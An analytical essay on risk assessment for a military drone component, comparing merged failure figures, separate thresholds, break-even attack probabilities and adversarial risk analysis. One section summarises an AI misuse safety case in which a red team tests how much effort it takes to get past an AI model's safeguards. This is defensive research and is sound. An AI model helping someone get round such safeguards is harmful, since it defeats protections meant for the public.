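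The committee behind the National Academies' 2008 review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk. In one chapter, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the committee concluded that event trees with probabilities are not enough on their own to model terrorism. Five of its members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) set out the main complaints for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They wrote that the department had failed to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries, had built models more complicated than the data could support, and had given little help to people choosing between countermeasures.

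One argument by Parnell and colleagues needs some repair. They imagine experts before September 2001 assigning a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing aircraft as the weapon. The product would have been tiny, so the risk would have looked insignificant. But a tiny probability for one scenario can be correct, since the total risk is the sum of a great many unlikely scenarios. The mistake is to judge the choice of weapon separately from the choice of target. Once a group has decided to destroy two skyscrapers, it looks for a weapon that can do so, and aircraft become much more likely than they would seem on a general list of weapons.

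The committee proposed three replacements: a decision model of the terrorists' choices; a model in which the defender prepares, the attacker responds and the defender then reacts; and a game-theoretic model with random consequences. In all three, the analyst enters the terrorists' aims and the model calculates their actions, so nobody has to guess probabilities for those actions. The later literature is not independent of these proposals. Gerald Brown, who wrote the 2011 papers with Cox, and David Banks, a leading developer of one of the methods below, belonged to the committee and wrote the commentary with Parnell.

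A second committee looked at the department's methods more broadly in the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). It considered threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable framework for breaking risk into parts, and accepted multiplying the three for natural hazards. It also found the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes close to the state of the art. Even mature risk assessments are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten, but analysts have long records of floods and earthquakes and can compare predictions with what happened.

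The National Research Council judged the product inadequate as a tool for terrorism risk. The committee accepted that analysts could, in principle, handle dependence between the factors by estimating conditional probabilities and multiplying those. It saw no such simple remedy for feedback, where a choice that affects one factor changes the others. The merged figure has the same two faults. A worst-case *w* deals with the dependence on fog, but *p* still changes with the design.

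The committee also recommended against combining terrorism and natural disasters in "one meaningful indicator of risk", because the threat from terrorists is too uncertain, the social consequences of terrorism are hard to analyse, and the two fields use different methods. The first reason applies fully to the drone, but the second applies less, because both terms of the merged figure count the same kind of failure. The committee was more willing to use a single model to compare protective measures, since one measure may help against several hazards. Better hospitals, for example, are useful in both an epidemic and a biological attack. Similarly, a better camera that lowered both *r* and *w* would lower the merged figure at any fixed *p*.

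When the Federal Emergency Management Agency applied the formula to the department's grant programmes, it set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant, partly because it lacked the staff to assess them all. It usually weighted threat at 20% and consequence at 80%, and for some programmes it cut threat to 10% so that the results would depend less on assumptions about terrorists. Population dominated the consequence term, and the National Research Council observed that the formula therefore more or less ranked places by population.

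### Calculating the attack probability from a model of the attacker

If *p* depends on the design, an analyst can try to work out how. In the simplest attacker-defender game, the attacker observes the design and picks the most rewarding response, so the defender chooses the design that leaves the least damage after that response. The method needs the attacker's payoffs, which the standard version assumes the defender knows. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, consider this assumption unrealistic in security work, where adversaries conceal what they want and believe. Adversarial risk analysis still solves the attacker's problem, but puts probability distributions on whatever the defender does not know about the attacker.

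As an example with invented numbers, suppose the adversary has an opportunity to put a patch on a protected object in 2% of engagements.

1. **The attacker's utilities.** A mistaken strike is worth something to the adversary, and each attack costs something in material and risk of exposure. Let *b* be the value of a success divided by the cost of an attempt. If the adversary believes that an attack succeeds with probability *w*, attacking is worthwhile when *wb* > 1, which means when *b* is greater than 1/*w*.
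2. **The defender's uncertainty.** The analyst does not know *b*, and judges that any value from 0 to 10 is equally likely.
3. **Simulation.** A computer draws a value of *b*, works out what that adversary would do, and repeats this thousands of times. With *w* = 0.30 the cut-off is 3.33, so a draw of 2.1 means no attack and a draw of 7.8 means an attack. About two-thirds of the draws lead to an attack.
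4. **The attack probability.** Two-thirds of 2% gives *p* = 0.0133.

If only one quantity were unknown, the analyst could do this by hand. Simulation becomes useful when the adversary's values, beliefs and resources are all uncertain.

The result now varies with the design. Lowering *w* to 0.20 raises the cut-off to 5 and reduces *p* to 0.01. Lowering *w* to 0.10 raises the cut-off to 10 and reduces *p* to zero. If the analyst instead knew that *b* was 6, as in the simple game, the adversary would take every opportunity against the first two designs and none against the third.

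Step 1 depends on the adversary's belief about the chance of success. Suppose the programme chooses the stronger hardening, with *w* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.002, but keeps it secret. The adversary still believes that attacks succeed 30% of the time and keeps attacking with probability 0.0133, so the merged figure is 0.0033. If the adversary knows about the hardening and believes it works, there are no attacks and the figure is 0.0020. Using *w* as the adversary's belief is cautious unless the adversary is overconfident, in which case the model predicts too few attacks.

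Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, apply the method to a simplified version of a real case, a Spanish document-management firm with 60 people and 90 computers. A competitor may try to steal the firm's customers by flooding its website with traffic. The competitor can make up to 30 attempts, each lasting a day and costing €792, and gains whatever market share the firm loses. Each attempt has a 0.2% chance of exposing the competitor, which would cost it about €2.4 million. In the model, the competitor is also risk-seeking. The researchers assign probability distributions to the length and strength of an attack, how quickly customers leave, the chance of exposure and the competitor's appetite for risk, and simulate 1,000 competitors for each level of protection.

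Every simulated competitor attacked when the firm had no protection or a service that absorbs 2, 5 or 10 gigabits of traffic per second. Most attacked at least 25 times when protection was 5 gigabits or less, but the number of attempts varied widely at 10 gigabits. None attacked at 1,000 gigabits, so the probability of at least one attack fell from 1 to 0 between the two highest levels of protection. The firm could not have learned this from a fixed attack rate taken from its own records.

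The same case includes fires and ordinary computer viruses, which the researchers treat as accidents. They estimated a 2.2% annual chance of fire from five years of fire-brigade records, and weighed fires, viruses and attacks together in an expected-utility calculation. In that sense, adversarial risk analysis keeps a single figure by combining an accidental part based on data with a hostile part based on a model of the attacker's reasoning.

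### Effort as a deterrent to misuse

An example from AI safety makes the number of attempts depend on how hard the attack is. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that an AI assistant's safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has a red team try to get round the safeguards and estimates how much effort that takes. The developer then uses the estimate in a quantitative model of how far the extra effort dissuades people from misusing the assistant.

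An invented example shows why this differs from a worst-case claim. Suppose that 100 people a year would try to misuse the assistant if it took a week, and 10 if it took a month. A safeguard that raises the effort from a week to a month cuts the number of serious attempts from 100 to 10 a year. If everyone who spends the required time succeeds, the conditional worst-case figure *w* is 1 both before and after, so it reflects none of this benefit.

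The argument applies only partly to the drone. A developer faces many separate people, some of whom will plausibly give up at each level of difficulty. A military may face one organised enemy with a budget, and a single decision by that enemy can change the probability of attack in every engagement at once. The enemy also needs to design a successful patch only once, and can then print copies cheaply. In either setting, the relevant effort is the next attacker's, which may be far lower than the first's.

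### How much the answer depends on the assumed utilities

Most of the numbers in an attacker model are judgements, and changing them can change the decision. The table below gives the merged figure for three options from the previous section, in failures per 10,000 engagements. The first results column holds *p* at 0.01. The others use the attacker model above, with different upper limits on *b*, the value of a success relative to the cost of an attempt.

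| Option | *r* | *w* | *p* fixed at 0.01 | *b* up to 4 | *b* up to 10 | *b* up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.30 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Hardening against attack | 0.001 | 0.20 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Stronger hardening that costs reliability | 0.002 | 0.10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

If *b* can be as high as 10, the stronger hardening is the best option, because it deters every attack. But the milder hardening deters every attack if *b* never exceeds 4, and the programme would then lose reliability without any benefit by choosing the stronger one. An official with a threshold τ of 0.004 would accept the original component under the lowest range of *b* and reject it under the other two. The analyst now has to argue about how much the adversary wants a propaganda victory instead of about *p*, and trials of the component cannot settle either question.

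The milder hardening beats doing nothing in every column of the table, so a programme choosing between those two does not need to know *b*. Comparisons like this are a better use of the model than a single acceptance figure, which varies by a factor of three across the first row.

The website case also appears to be sensitive to the model's assumptions. With protection of 10 gigabits per second, an attempt has only about a 3% chance of getting through, using the model's average values. A successful attack lasts four hours on average and wins the attacker customers worth roughly €40,000, so the expected gain is about €1,200 per attempt. The expected cost is about €5,700, mostly from the risk of exposure. On those averages, a competitor who cared only about expected profit would not attack, yet all 1,000 simulated competitors did. The assumed taste for risk presumably explains the difference.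 Rios Insua and colleagues recommend checking how the results change with the inputs, especially since many inputs are judgements and the best few defences scored almost equally, but they do not report such a check.

Supporters such as Banks and colleagues reply that solutions from adversarial risk analysis tend to be more robust than game-theoretic equilibria, because they allow for uncertainty about the attacker's judgements and do not rely on point estimates. Banks and colleagues also recognise that the attacker may not be maximising anything. An analyst can give one-third weight each to an attacker who seeks an equilibrium, one who does not think strategically, and one who assumes that the defender does not think strategically. This is better than claiming to know how the attacker thinks, but the analyst still chooses the weights and ranges, and the table shows that the choice of range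 can reverse a ranking. Brown and Cox prefer to avoid the choice by looking for a defence that performs acceptably across a set of attack probabilities.

### Whether anyone can check an attacker model

Flood forecasters can check their predictions against later floods. For attacks without precedent, the National Research Council quotes a group of experts who concluded that nobody can validate a model that predicts rare events that have not yet happened. This applies to models of the attacker's reasoning as much as to directly estimated probabilities. Rios Insua and colleagues simulate attacks on the Spanish firm but do not compare their probabilities with the attacks that similar firms suffered.

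Developers sometimes use a weaker test. When the committee asked whether anyone had validated a Homeland Security tool for ranking threats to ports and bridges, the contractors answered that it had passed "face validation". This meant that either the tool's results had not surprised experts, or the developers had adjusted the tool when they did. Such a test cannot detect a mistake that the experts share, and it would lead developers to discard any correct prediction that surprised the experts.

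High accuracy on past data can also be misleading. Brown and Cox, replying to Ezell, quote an evaluation of a US military research project that aimed to forecast political crises with 80% accuracy. The evaluators found that a naive model could come close to that target using little more than past values of the outcome and facts such as a country's population and terrain. A model that uses only past values misses the start and end of every conflict. An estimate of *p* from last month's engagements could likewise be accurate while the adversary had no working patch, then fail in the week they acquired one.

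Some parts of an attacker model are easier to check than the whole. A red team can record how long it takes to make a working patch, what it costs, and whether a known change to the component forces the team to start over. Those measurements would narrow the estimate of the cost side of *b*. How much an enemy values a burning ambulance has to be estimated from intelligence, and the enemy has good reason to hide it.

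## The case for separate criteria with separate thresholds

An official who distrusts every estimate of *p* might try to do without one. The alternative is to set one threshold, τ<sub>r</sub>, for the natural failure rate and another, τ<sub>w</sub>, for the worst-case claim, and to accept a component only if

$$r \le \tau_r \quad \text{and} \quad w \le \tau_w.$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0.001 for *r* and 0.35 for *w*. The component in the running example has *r* = 0.001 and *w* = 0.30, so it passes, and nobody has to guess how often the adversary will attack. Some regulators already use separate criteria for accidents and attacks.

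People defend this rule with two claims. The strong claim is that *r* and *w* share no scale, so adding them is as meaningless as adding metres to kilograms. The weak claim is that an official could combine them but will make better decisions by keeping them apart. If only the weak claim is right, the merged figure may still be useful for some purposes, such as dividing up a budget.

### Adding probabilities and comparing possibilities

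In *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, a preprint from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Eisenberg and Alderson (2026) come close to the strong claim. They start from a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence, and argue that it is only data until someone decides how to combine the likelihoods. Many risk analysts, by contrast, treat such a list as a description of risk.

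If the likelihoods are probabilities, the analyst scales them to add up to 1, and the chance that one of several scenarios occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The other option is possibility theory, a way of describing how plausible an event is. Here the analyst scales the likelihoods so that the largest equals 1, and the possibility that one of several scenarios occurs is the largest of their possibilities. For a set of scenarios *A*,

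$$P(A) = \sum_{s \in A} p(s) \qquad \text{but} \qquad \Pi(A) = \max_{s \in A} \pi(s).$$

If an adversary has ten patches and an analyst gives each a 2% probability of being the one used in a given engagement, the probability that the adversary uses one of them is 20%. If the analyst instead gives each patch a possibility of 0.02, the possibility that the adversary uses one of them is still 0.02.

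A possibility of 1 is also a weaker statement than a probability of 1. *Uncertainty Analysis of the Adequacy Assessment Model of a Distributed Generation System* (2012) explains that a possibility of 1 means an outcome would be normal or unsurprising, not certain. "The adversary attacks" and "the adversary does not attack" can therefore both have a possibility of 1.

Eisenberg and Alderson associate probabilities with risk and reliability analysis, and possibilities with adversarial and safety analysis. They conclude that the four analyses should remain distinct, because each can lead to a different design for the same system.

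### A power grid with three best designs

The main example is a small power grid with four states. The consequence of a blackout is the energy, in megawatt-hours (MWh), that customers needed but did not get.

| State | Probability | Possibility | Energy lost (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.849 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate blackout | 0.10 | 0.12 | 15 |
| Large blackout | 0.05 | 0.06 | 20 |
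| Severe blackout | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 1,000 |

The grid's owner can afford one of three designs, each of which removes the consequences of one kind of blackout.

| Design | Expected loss (MWh) | Probability of losing 20 MWh or more | Worst case (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.5 | 0.051 | 1,000 |
| Prevent moderate blackouts | 2.0 | 0.051 | 1,000 |
| Prevent large blackouts | 2.5 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
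| Prevent severe blackouts | 2.5 | 0.050 | 20 |

An owner who wants the lowest expected loss should prevent the moderate blackouts. One who wants the fewest losses of 20 MWh or more should prevent the large blackouts, and one who fears the worst case should prevent the severe blackouts.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not support the strong claim. Eisenberg and Alderson define the worst case as the largest consequence in the list, so it does not depend on the possibilities, and anyone could fill in the whole second table without possibility theory. Choosing by expected loss also leads to a different design than choosing by the probability of a large loss, although both are calculated from the same probabilities. The example therefore shows that criteria can lead to different choices, which can happen even on a common scale.

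A variation on the example does use the possibilities. Since analysts of a real grid cannot study every scenario, they might ignore those with a likelihood of 0.001 or less. The severe blackout then drops out of the expected loss, because its probability is exactly 0.001, but stays in the worst case, because its possibility is 0.0012. But the possibilities in this example are the probabilities divided by 0.849, so a cutoff of 0.001 for possibility is the same as a cutoff of 0.00085 for probability. The severe blackout stays in the worst case only because that cutoff is lower.

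Eisenberg and Alderson's final example, with five states, gives better support. They assign the possibilities independently of the probabilities. One blackout has a probability of 0.05 and a possibility of 0.25, while another is slightly less probable, at 0.04, but twice as possible. They add a fourth measure, the largest possibility of losing 20 MWh or more, and a fourth design does best on this measure but on none of the others. Evidently, ranking events by an expert's sense of what is plausible can give a different order from ranking them by probability. The numbers are invented, though, and the example gives no method for deciding that one blackout is twice as possible as another.

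### Possibility as an upper bound on probability

Another difficulty for the strong claim is that mathematicians often read a possibility as an upper bound on a probability. *A measure of evidence based on the likelihood-ratio statistics* (2015) traces this reading to a principle Dubois and Prade proposed in 1982, that the probability of an event should never exceed its possibility. As *Distributionally robust possibilistic optimization problems* (2021) sets out, possibilities on this reading describe a set of probability distributions. They therefore share a scale with probabilities.

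An official could then put them straight into the merged figure. If an intelligence officer gives an attack a possibility of 0.01, *p* is at most 0.01, and the merged figure for the running example is at most 0.0040. If the officer can say only that an attack would not be surprising, its possibility is 1, so *p* could be anything from 0 to 1 and the merged figure could be as high as the larger of *r* and *w*, which is 0.30. Taking the maximum of *r* and *w* therefore gives the same answer as merging them with no information about *p*.

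Possibilities don't always work as upper bounds on probability. In the four-state grid, the probability of any blackout is 0.151, but the largest possibility assigned to a blackout is 0.12. A standard conversion avoids this by setting each state's possibility to the total probability of all states no likelier than it, including itself. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) compares this to calculating a p-value. The conversion would give the moderate blackout a possibility of 0.151. The independently assigned possibilities in the five-state example already satisfy Dubois and Prade's principle.

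Eisenberg and Alderson reject this reading. They say it views possibility through a probabilistic lens, and that the two approaches can still lead to different decisions. Their reply may be fair where experts assign possibilities without thinking about probabilities. But *w* is a limit on a set of failure probabilities, and a red team can test it by counting how often the component fails under a given attack. The natural failure rate measures the same failures in the same unit. The strong claim is therefore wrong for the drone, because *r* and *w* do share a scale. What the official lacks is *p*.

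### Steps of an attack that engineers cannot estimate

Peter Ladkin, who writes about the safety of computer-controlled systems, directs a similar objection at *p* itself. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, he divides the exploitation of a software flaw into five levels:

1. The flaw exists, but nobody knows about it.
2. Someone knows about it, but not what would trigger it.
3. Someone knows which state of the software causes harm, but not how to bring that state about.
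4. Someone has an exploit, a working way to bring it about.
5. The exploit is inside the system, waiting for someone to activate it.

At the first three levels, the chance of harm is the same as it would be without an attack. Ladkin thinks engineers should not speak of a probability at the last two levels, because harm there depends on whether somebody has the motive, skill and access to use the exploit. He asks how an engineer could estimate the probability that an attacker has just argued with a lover and wants to break something. Such facts can also change considerably while the engineering stays the same.

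Johnson's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020), illustrates the point with an attack that floods a web server with incomplete requests. Such floods are unlikely in general but almost certain once somebody has targeted the server, so Johnson calls attack an "almost-Boolean" variable, meaning that it is nearly always either on or off. An average *p* for the drone would likewise be wrong both before and after an enemy commander orders the use of patches.

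Ladkin proposes classifying a flaw by the level it has reached and the severity of the harm it could cause, rather than by a probability. This would not help much with the drone. A patch is an external attack, and Ladkin's scale for external attacks reaches its highest level once an exploit exists, so a component that a known patch fools 30% of the time would get the same classification as one that it fools 5% of the time.

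Ladkin has also described how to decide without probabilities. Johnson summarises the method from Ladkin's analysis of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which was lost over Ukraine in July 2014. Analysts would list the hostile acts that could endanger an airliner, construct scenarios leading to each, rank the scenarios by plausibility, and decide whether to use the airspace. This works well when airlines can fly another route at little cost. If the detour were very expensive, the airline would have to weigh the plausibility of an attack against the cost of avoiding it, and would be close to estimating a probability again.

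Ladkin's argument shows at most that engineers should not supply *p*. An intelligence officer can still state a value for it as a judgement, a practice that Ezell and colleagues defend. That is a good reason to accept the weak claim, that the officer's judgement should be kept separate from the engineers' evidence.

### Separate evidence, responsibility and expiry dates

Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, argue that a single measure of safety and security risk discards too much information about uncertainty. A merged figure of 0.0040, for example, does not show that *p* is far less certain than *r*. Johnson and Kelly would still use probabilities to test how sensitive a conclusion is to its assumptions and to decide how much assurance a system needs.

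Separate figures also make it easier to find out who was wrong. If the drone hits more ambulances than a merged figure allowed for, the test team, the security team and the intelligence officer can each blame somebody else's input. With separate figures, if investigators find that patches from the stated attack set fooled the component in 60 of 100 attacks, the security team's claim of 0.30 was wrong whatever the value of *p*. Separate figures do not settle who is responsible for the decision to use the drone. Johnson lists responsibility for joint safety and security decisions as an open research problem, and an official who signs off both thresholds still accepts a risk of attack that neither team has estimated.

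Johnson and Kelly observe that safety certification requires an open argument, which can show attackers where a system is weak. With separate reports, a military could publish its evidence for *r* and restrict its evidence for *w*.

The two figures also go out of date at different times. The bound on *r* holds for as long as the component and its operational profile stay the same, but a new kind of patch can suddenly invalidate *w*. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, point out that security controls weaken as attackers and their technology improve, and that this may shorten the planned life of equipment. Suppose the security team discovers a patch that raises *w* from 0.30 to 0.60. At *p* = 0.01, the merged figure rises from 0.0040 to 0.0070. An official with a merged threshold of 0.01 would keep the drone in service, while one with a threshold of 0.35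 for *w* would withdraw it.

A merged figure is most dangerous when somebody has guessed too low a value for *p*. Take a merged threshold of 0.002 and a guess of *p* = 0.001. A component with *r* = 0.001 then passes even if every attack succeeds, because

$$0.999 \times 0.001 + 0.001 \times 1 < 0.002.$$

If *p* is really 0.1, that component fails in about 10% of engagements. But any component that meets the separate thresholds has a merged figure of at most 0.001(1 − *p*) + 0.35*p*, which is 0.036 when *p* is 0.1 and never more than 0.35. The official gets that guarantee without trusting anyone's estimate of *p*.

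### One argument with two figures

Safety and security teams that work separately can miss problems that arise between them. Johnson's thesis opens with Aurora, a test in which researchers made a 27-tonne generator explode in less than four minutes. The attack exploited the digital relays that were meant to stop the generator from connecting to the grid while out of step with it. A safety engineer would have counted these relays as protection, although a security engineer would have seen them as a way in. A US national laboratory had described this kind of weakness in 2004, yet six years after the test only two manufacturers sold devices that protected against it.

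Johnson and Kelly developed an approach at York called independent co-assurance, in which safety and security teams keep their own methods and experts but exchange information at agreed synchronisation points. For the drone, any change to the model would have to be one of those points. Suppose the security team retrains the component, which lowers *w* from 0.30 to 0.10 but raises *r* from 0.001 to 0.002, like the stronger hardening in the earlier tables. If the testers do not hear about it, the official will see *r* = 0.001 from the old version beside *w* = 0.10 from the new one, and both figures will meet their thresholds even though no version of the component has both.

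The evidence for the York approach is limited. Johnson applied it to documents from a railway project and found six synchronisation points, then found seven in procedures for investigating accidents and cyberattacks. The documents did not contain enough detail to plan how real teams would work together. Johnson acknowledges that the best evidence would come from comparing real projects that used different approaches, but this was beyond the scope of a doctorate. The approach includes no method for making trade-offs, so it would help an official obtain reliable values of *r* and *w*, but not choose between two components.

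Bloomfield and colleagues, by contrast, want a single safety case that covers security. They take an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump and check how an attacker could affect each claim. The hazards stay the same, but the likelihood that they lead to an accident may change because the people around the device may no longer be benevolent. For example, the claim that the device will remain safe now has to cover malicious events as well as worn-out parts. They find that a significant part of the case must address security explicitly.

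British guidance has moved in the same direction. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, write that treating safety and security as separate disciplines is no longer feasible. *Security-informed safety*, a page from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider security. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), offers a framework for one argument that covers both.

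None of this requires a single number. One safety case for the drone could claim that *r* is at most 0.001 and that *w* is at most 0.35, and support each claim with different evidence. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on how Chinese engineers should translate "safety" and "security", finds no conflict between the two approaches, because a security problem can defeat a safety argument without being a safety problem. Johnson and Kelly also want their separate teams to produce an integrated assurance case. The disagreement is mostly about how to organise the work, and both sides could accept separate thresholds.

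### Two systems in the wrong order

The main objection to separate thresholds is that they can force an official to reject a system that narrowly misses one threshold but does much better on the other. System X has *r* = 0.0009 and *w* = 0.30, and passes both thresholds. System Y has *r* = 0.0011 and *w* = 0.05. The official has to reject System Y because it misses the threshold for *r* by 0.0001, although attacks on it are only a sixth as likely to succeed as attacks on System X. The table shows their merged figures as failures per 10,000 engagements.

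| Attack probability *p* | System X (accepted) | System Y (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.0008 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 0.01 | 39 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 308 | 60 |

The merged figures are equal when

$$0.0009(1-p) + 0.30p = 0.0011(1-p) + 0.05p,$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.0008. If the adversary attacks more often than about once in 1,250 engagements, the official has accepted the system with the higher merged figure. The possible losses are also very unequal. Choosing Y costs at most 2 extra failures in 10,000 engagements, when there are no attacks at all, while choosing X costs 23 extra failures if *p* is 0.01 and about 250 if *p* is 0.1.

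Supporters of separate thresholds might begin by asking for more tests. If the values of *r* are 95% bounds from clean records, Y had about 2,720 trials without a failure and needs only about 270 more to pass, so the official should order them. But more tests will not help if Y's true failure rate is above the threshold.

The same problem arises with any pair of thresholds, so they can't answer it by saying that the thresholds were badly chosen. With limits of 0.0012 and 0.10, Y would pass and X would fail. But under the original pair, a system with *r* = 0.001 and *w* = 0.35 just passes, while a system with *r* = 0.0011 that no attack can fool fails, even though the second has the lower merged figure whenever *p* exceeds about 0.0003. The problem comes from refusing all trade-offs at the limits. Refusing any increase in *r*, however far *w* falls, minimises failures only if *p* is 0, and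 refusing any increase in *w*, however far *r* falls, does so only if *p* is 1, so no single value of *p* justifies both refusals.

A more principled reply is that the official is not trying to minimise failures. Perhaps a military has a duty not to use a weapon that makes more than one mistake in 1,000 under ordinary conditions, however well it resists attack. The duty might be stricter for ordinary mistakes because the military alone is to blame for them, whereas the adversary shares the blame for a strike that a patch provoked. This argument is consistent and does not need a value for *p*. But its supporters have to accept that, if *p* is 0.01, following the rule could mean 23 more mistaken strikes per 10,000 engagements.

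Eisenberg and Alderson recommend looking at several measures, but they warn that this does not make decisions easier, because each option may be the best on some measure, as X and Y are. An official who does want to minimise failures could set loose limits, say 0.002 for *r* and 0.35 for *w*, and then choose among the systems that pass. Both X and Y would pass, and the choice between them would depend on whether *p* is above or below 0.0008, so the official would need to make a judgement about *p* but would not need a precise value. For example, two analysts who put *p* at 0.001 and 0.1 should both choose Y, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

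## Reporting a range or a break-even attack probability

Choosing between systems X and Y needed only a rough judgement about *p*, because Y was better whenever the adversary attacked more than about one engagement in 1,250. An official can approach the acceptance decision in the same way, using the formula for the merged figure but assuming no more about *p* than is known.

### A range instead of a single value

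Suppose the intelligence officer refuses to name one value for *p*, but is willing to say that the adversary attacks somewhere between one engagement in 1,000 and one in 20. The merged figure rises in a straight line with *p*, so the official only needs its values at the two ends. At one engagement in 1,000 it is 0.0013, as before, and at one in 20 it is

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.30 \approx 0.016.$$

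The report would then give a ceiling of between 13 and 160 failures in 10,000 engagements. An official whose threshold τ is 0.02 can accept the component, and one whose threshold is 0.001 can reject it, without arguing further about the adversary. If τ lies between 0.0013 and 0.016, the official can't decide from the range alone.

Statisticians use a similar formula to study data that contain a few bad observations. In Huber's contamination model, the observations follow the distribution

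$$F = (1-\epsilon)\Phi + \epsilon H,$$

where Φ is the normal distribution, ε is a known fraction, and *H* can be any distribution at all. An instrument might have normally distributed errors 95% of the time and produce garbage the other 5%. Huber looked for the estimator that holds up best when *H* is as unhelpful as possible, and found it between the mean and the median. The merged figure has the same form, with ordinary use in place of Φ, the adversary's choice of attack in place of *H*, and *p* in place of ε.

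The worst-case claim makes the official's problem easier than Huber's because it limits the damage from *H*. Without it, the official would have to assume that every attack succeeds, and at *p* = 0.05 the bound would be 0.051 instead of 0.016. But Huber treated ε as known, and the official does not know *p*. An upper limit on *p* is enough for a worst-case analysis, because a model with 5% contamination also covers any smaller amount, since *H* can consist partly of ordinary cases. The lower end of the officer's range therefore does not affect the worst case.

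### Judging by the worst value in the range

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, describe a person who has a set *C* of probability distributions instead of a single one. This person values each option *f* by its lowest expected utility over the set:

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\,dP.$$

If only failures matter, the lowest expected utility comes from the highest failure probability. The official would therefore judge the original component by the upper end of its range, 0.016. The rival from earlier sections has a failure probability of 0.004 per engagement whatever the adversary does, so the official would choose the rival. If the officer's range of attack probabilities had stopped at 0.009, the original's highest failure probability would have been 0.0037, and the official would have chosen the original. This rule is close to Brown and Cox's preference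 for defences that perform acceptably across a set of attack probabilities.

Gilboa and Schmeidler list conditions on a person's choices and prove that anyone who meets them chooses as if following this rule. One condition is aversion to uncertainty. For example, an official may be indifferent between a bet that pays if the adversary attacks the next engagement and a bet that pays if the adversary does not. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 50% chance of winning whatever *p* is, so an official who dislikes uncertainty may prefer the toss to either bet. The theorem does not show that officials ought to dislike uncertainty. It also derives the set *C* from the person's choices, so an official cannot use it to decide where the range for *p* should end.

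If nobody can put any bound on *p*, the official again has to use the larger of *r* and *w*, as when an attack had a possibility of 1. The natural failure rate then has no effect on the decision. A component that mistook one in five ambulances for targets in ordinary use would get the same score as the original if its *w* was also 0.30.

Even a restricted range can give odd results. Compare the original with a component that fails in 1.59% of engagements whatever the value of *p*. At *p* = 0.05 the original's figure is 1.595%, so the rule ranks the other component higher, although that component is better only when *p* is very close to 0.05 and fails about twelve times as often when *p* is 0.001. A less demanding rule would call one component better only if it had the lower figure at every value of *p* in the range. That avoids the odd result but often gives no answer. For example, it does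 not rank the original against the 0.4% rival, because their merged figures cross at about *p* = 0.01.

### The break-even attack probability

The official can also start from the threshold and ask how common attacks would have to be before the component became unacceptable. Setting the merged figure equal to τ gives

$$r + p^*(w-r) = \tau, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p^* = \frac{\tau-r}{w-r}.$$

With τ = 0.005, *p\** is 0.004/0.299, or about 0.013. The official only has to judge whether attacks are rarer than about one engagement in 75. An analyst who puts *p* at 0.0001 and one who puts it at 0.01 can agree to accept the component. The formula applies when τ lies between *r* and *w*. If *r* and *w* are both above τ, the component fails even if nobody attacks it, and if both are below τ, it passes even if the adversary attacks every time.

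The break-even value also shows when a range is enough to decide whether a component passes. The component passes if the whole range lies below *p\** and fails if the whole range lies above it. The officer's range of 0.001 to 0.05 contains the break-even value of 0.013, so the range alone doesn't settle the decision, though Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would reject the component.

The official should compare *p\** with the average of their beliefs about *p*, which a small chance of very frequent attacks can raise a long way. Suppose they are 90% sure that *p* is 0.001 but think there is a 10% chance that it is 0.2. The average is then 0.021, and the merged figure for the next engagement is 0.0072, well above the threshold. Being 90% sure that attacks are rarer than one engagement in 75 is therefore not a good enough reason to accept.

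For the improvements considered earlier, the break-even values are as follows.

| Improvement | *r* | *w* | Break-even if τ = 0.005 | Break-even if τ = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.30 | 1 in 75 | 1 in 199 |
| Better reliability | 0.0005 | 0.30 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 150 |
| Hardening against attack | 0.001 | 0.20 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 133 |
| Stronger hardening that costs reliability | 0.002 | 0.10 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 196 |

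The component with stronger hardening can tolerate the most attacks under the looser threshold, but it is hardly better than the original under the stricter one, because its natural failures already account for 0.002 of the permitted 0.0025. A programme that ranks designs by *p\** therefore has to set τ first.

### Break-even analysis of a border rule

The White House budget office directs US agencies to weigh the costs of a proposed regulation against its benefits. The main benefit of a counterterrorism rule is attacks that never happen, which are hard to count. Willis and LaTourrette (2008), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit‐Cost Analysis*, proposed working out how effective a rule would have to be to cover its cost. They applied this to a proposal to require US citizens to show a passport or similar document when entering the country by land.

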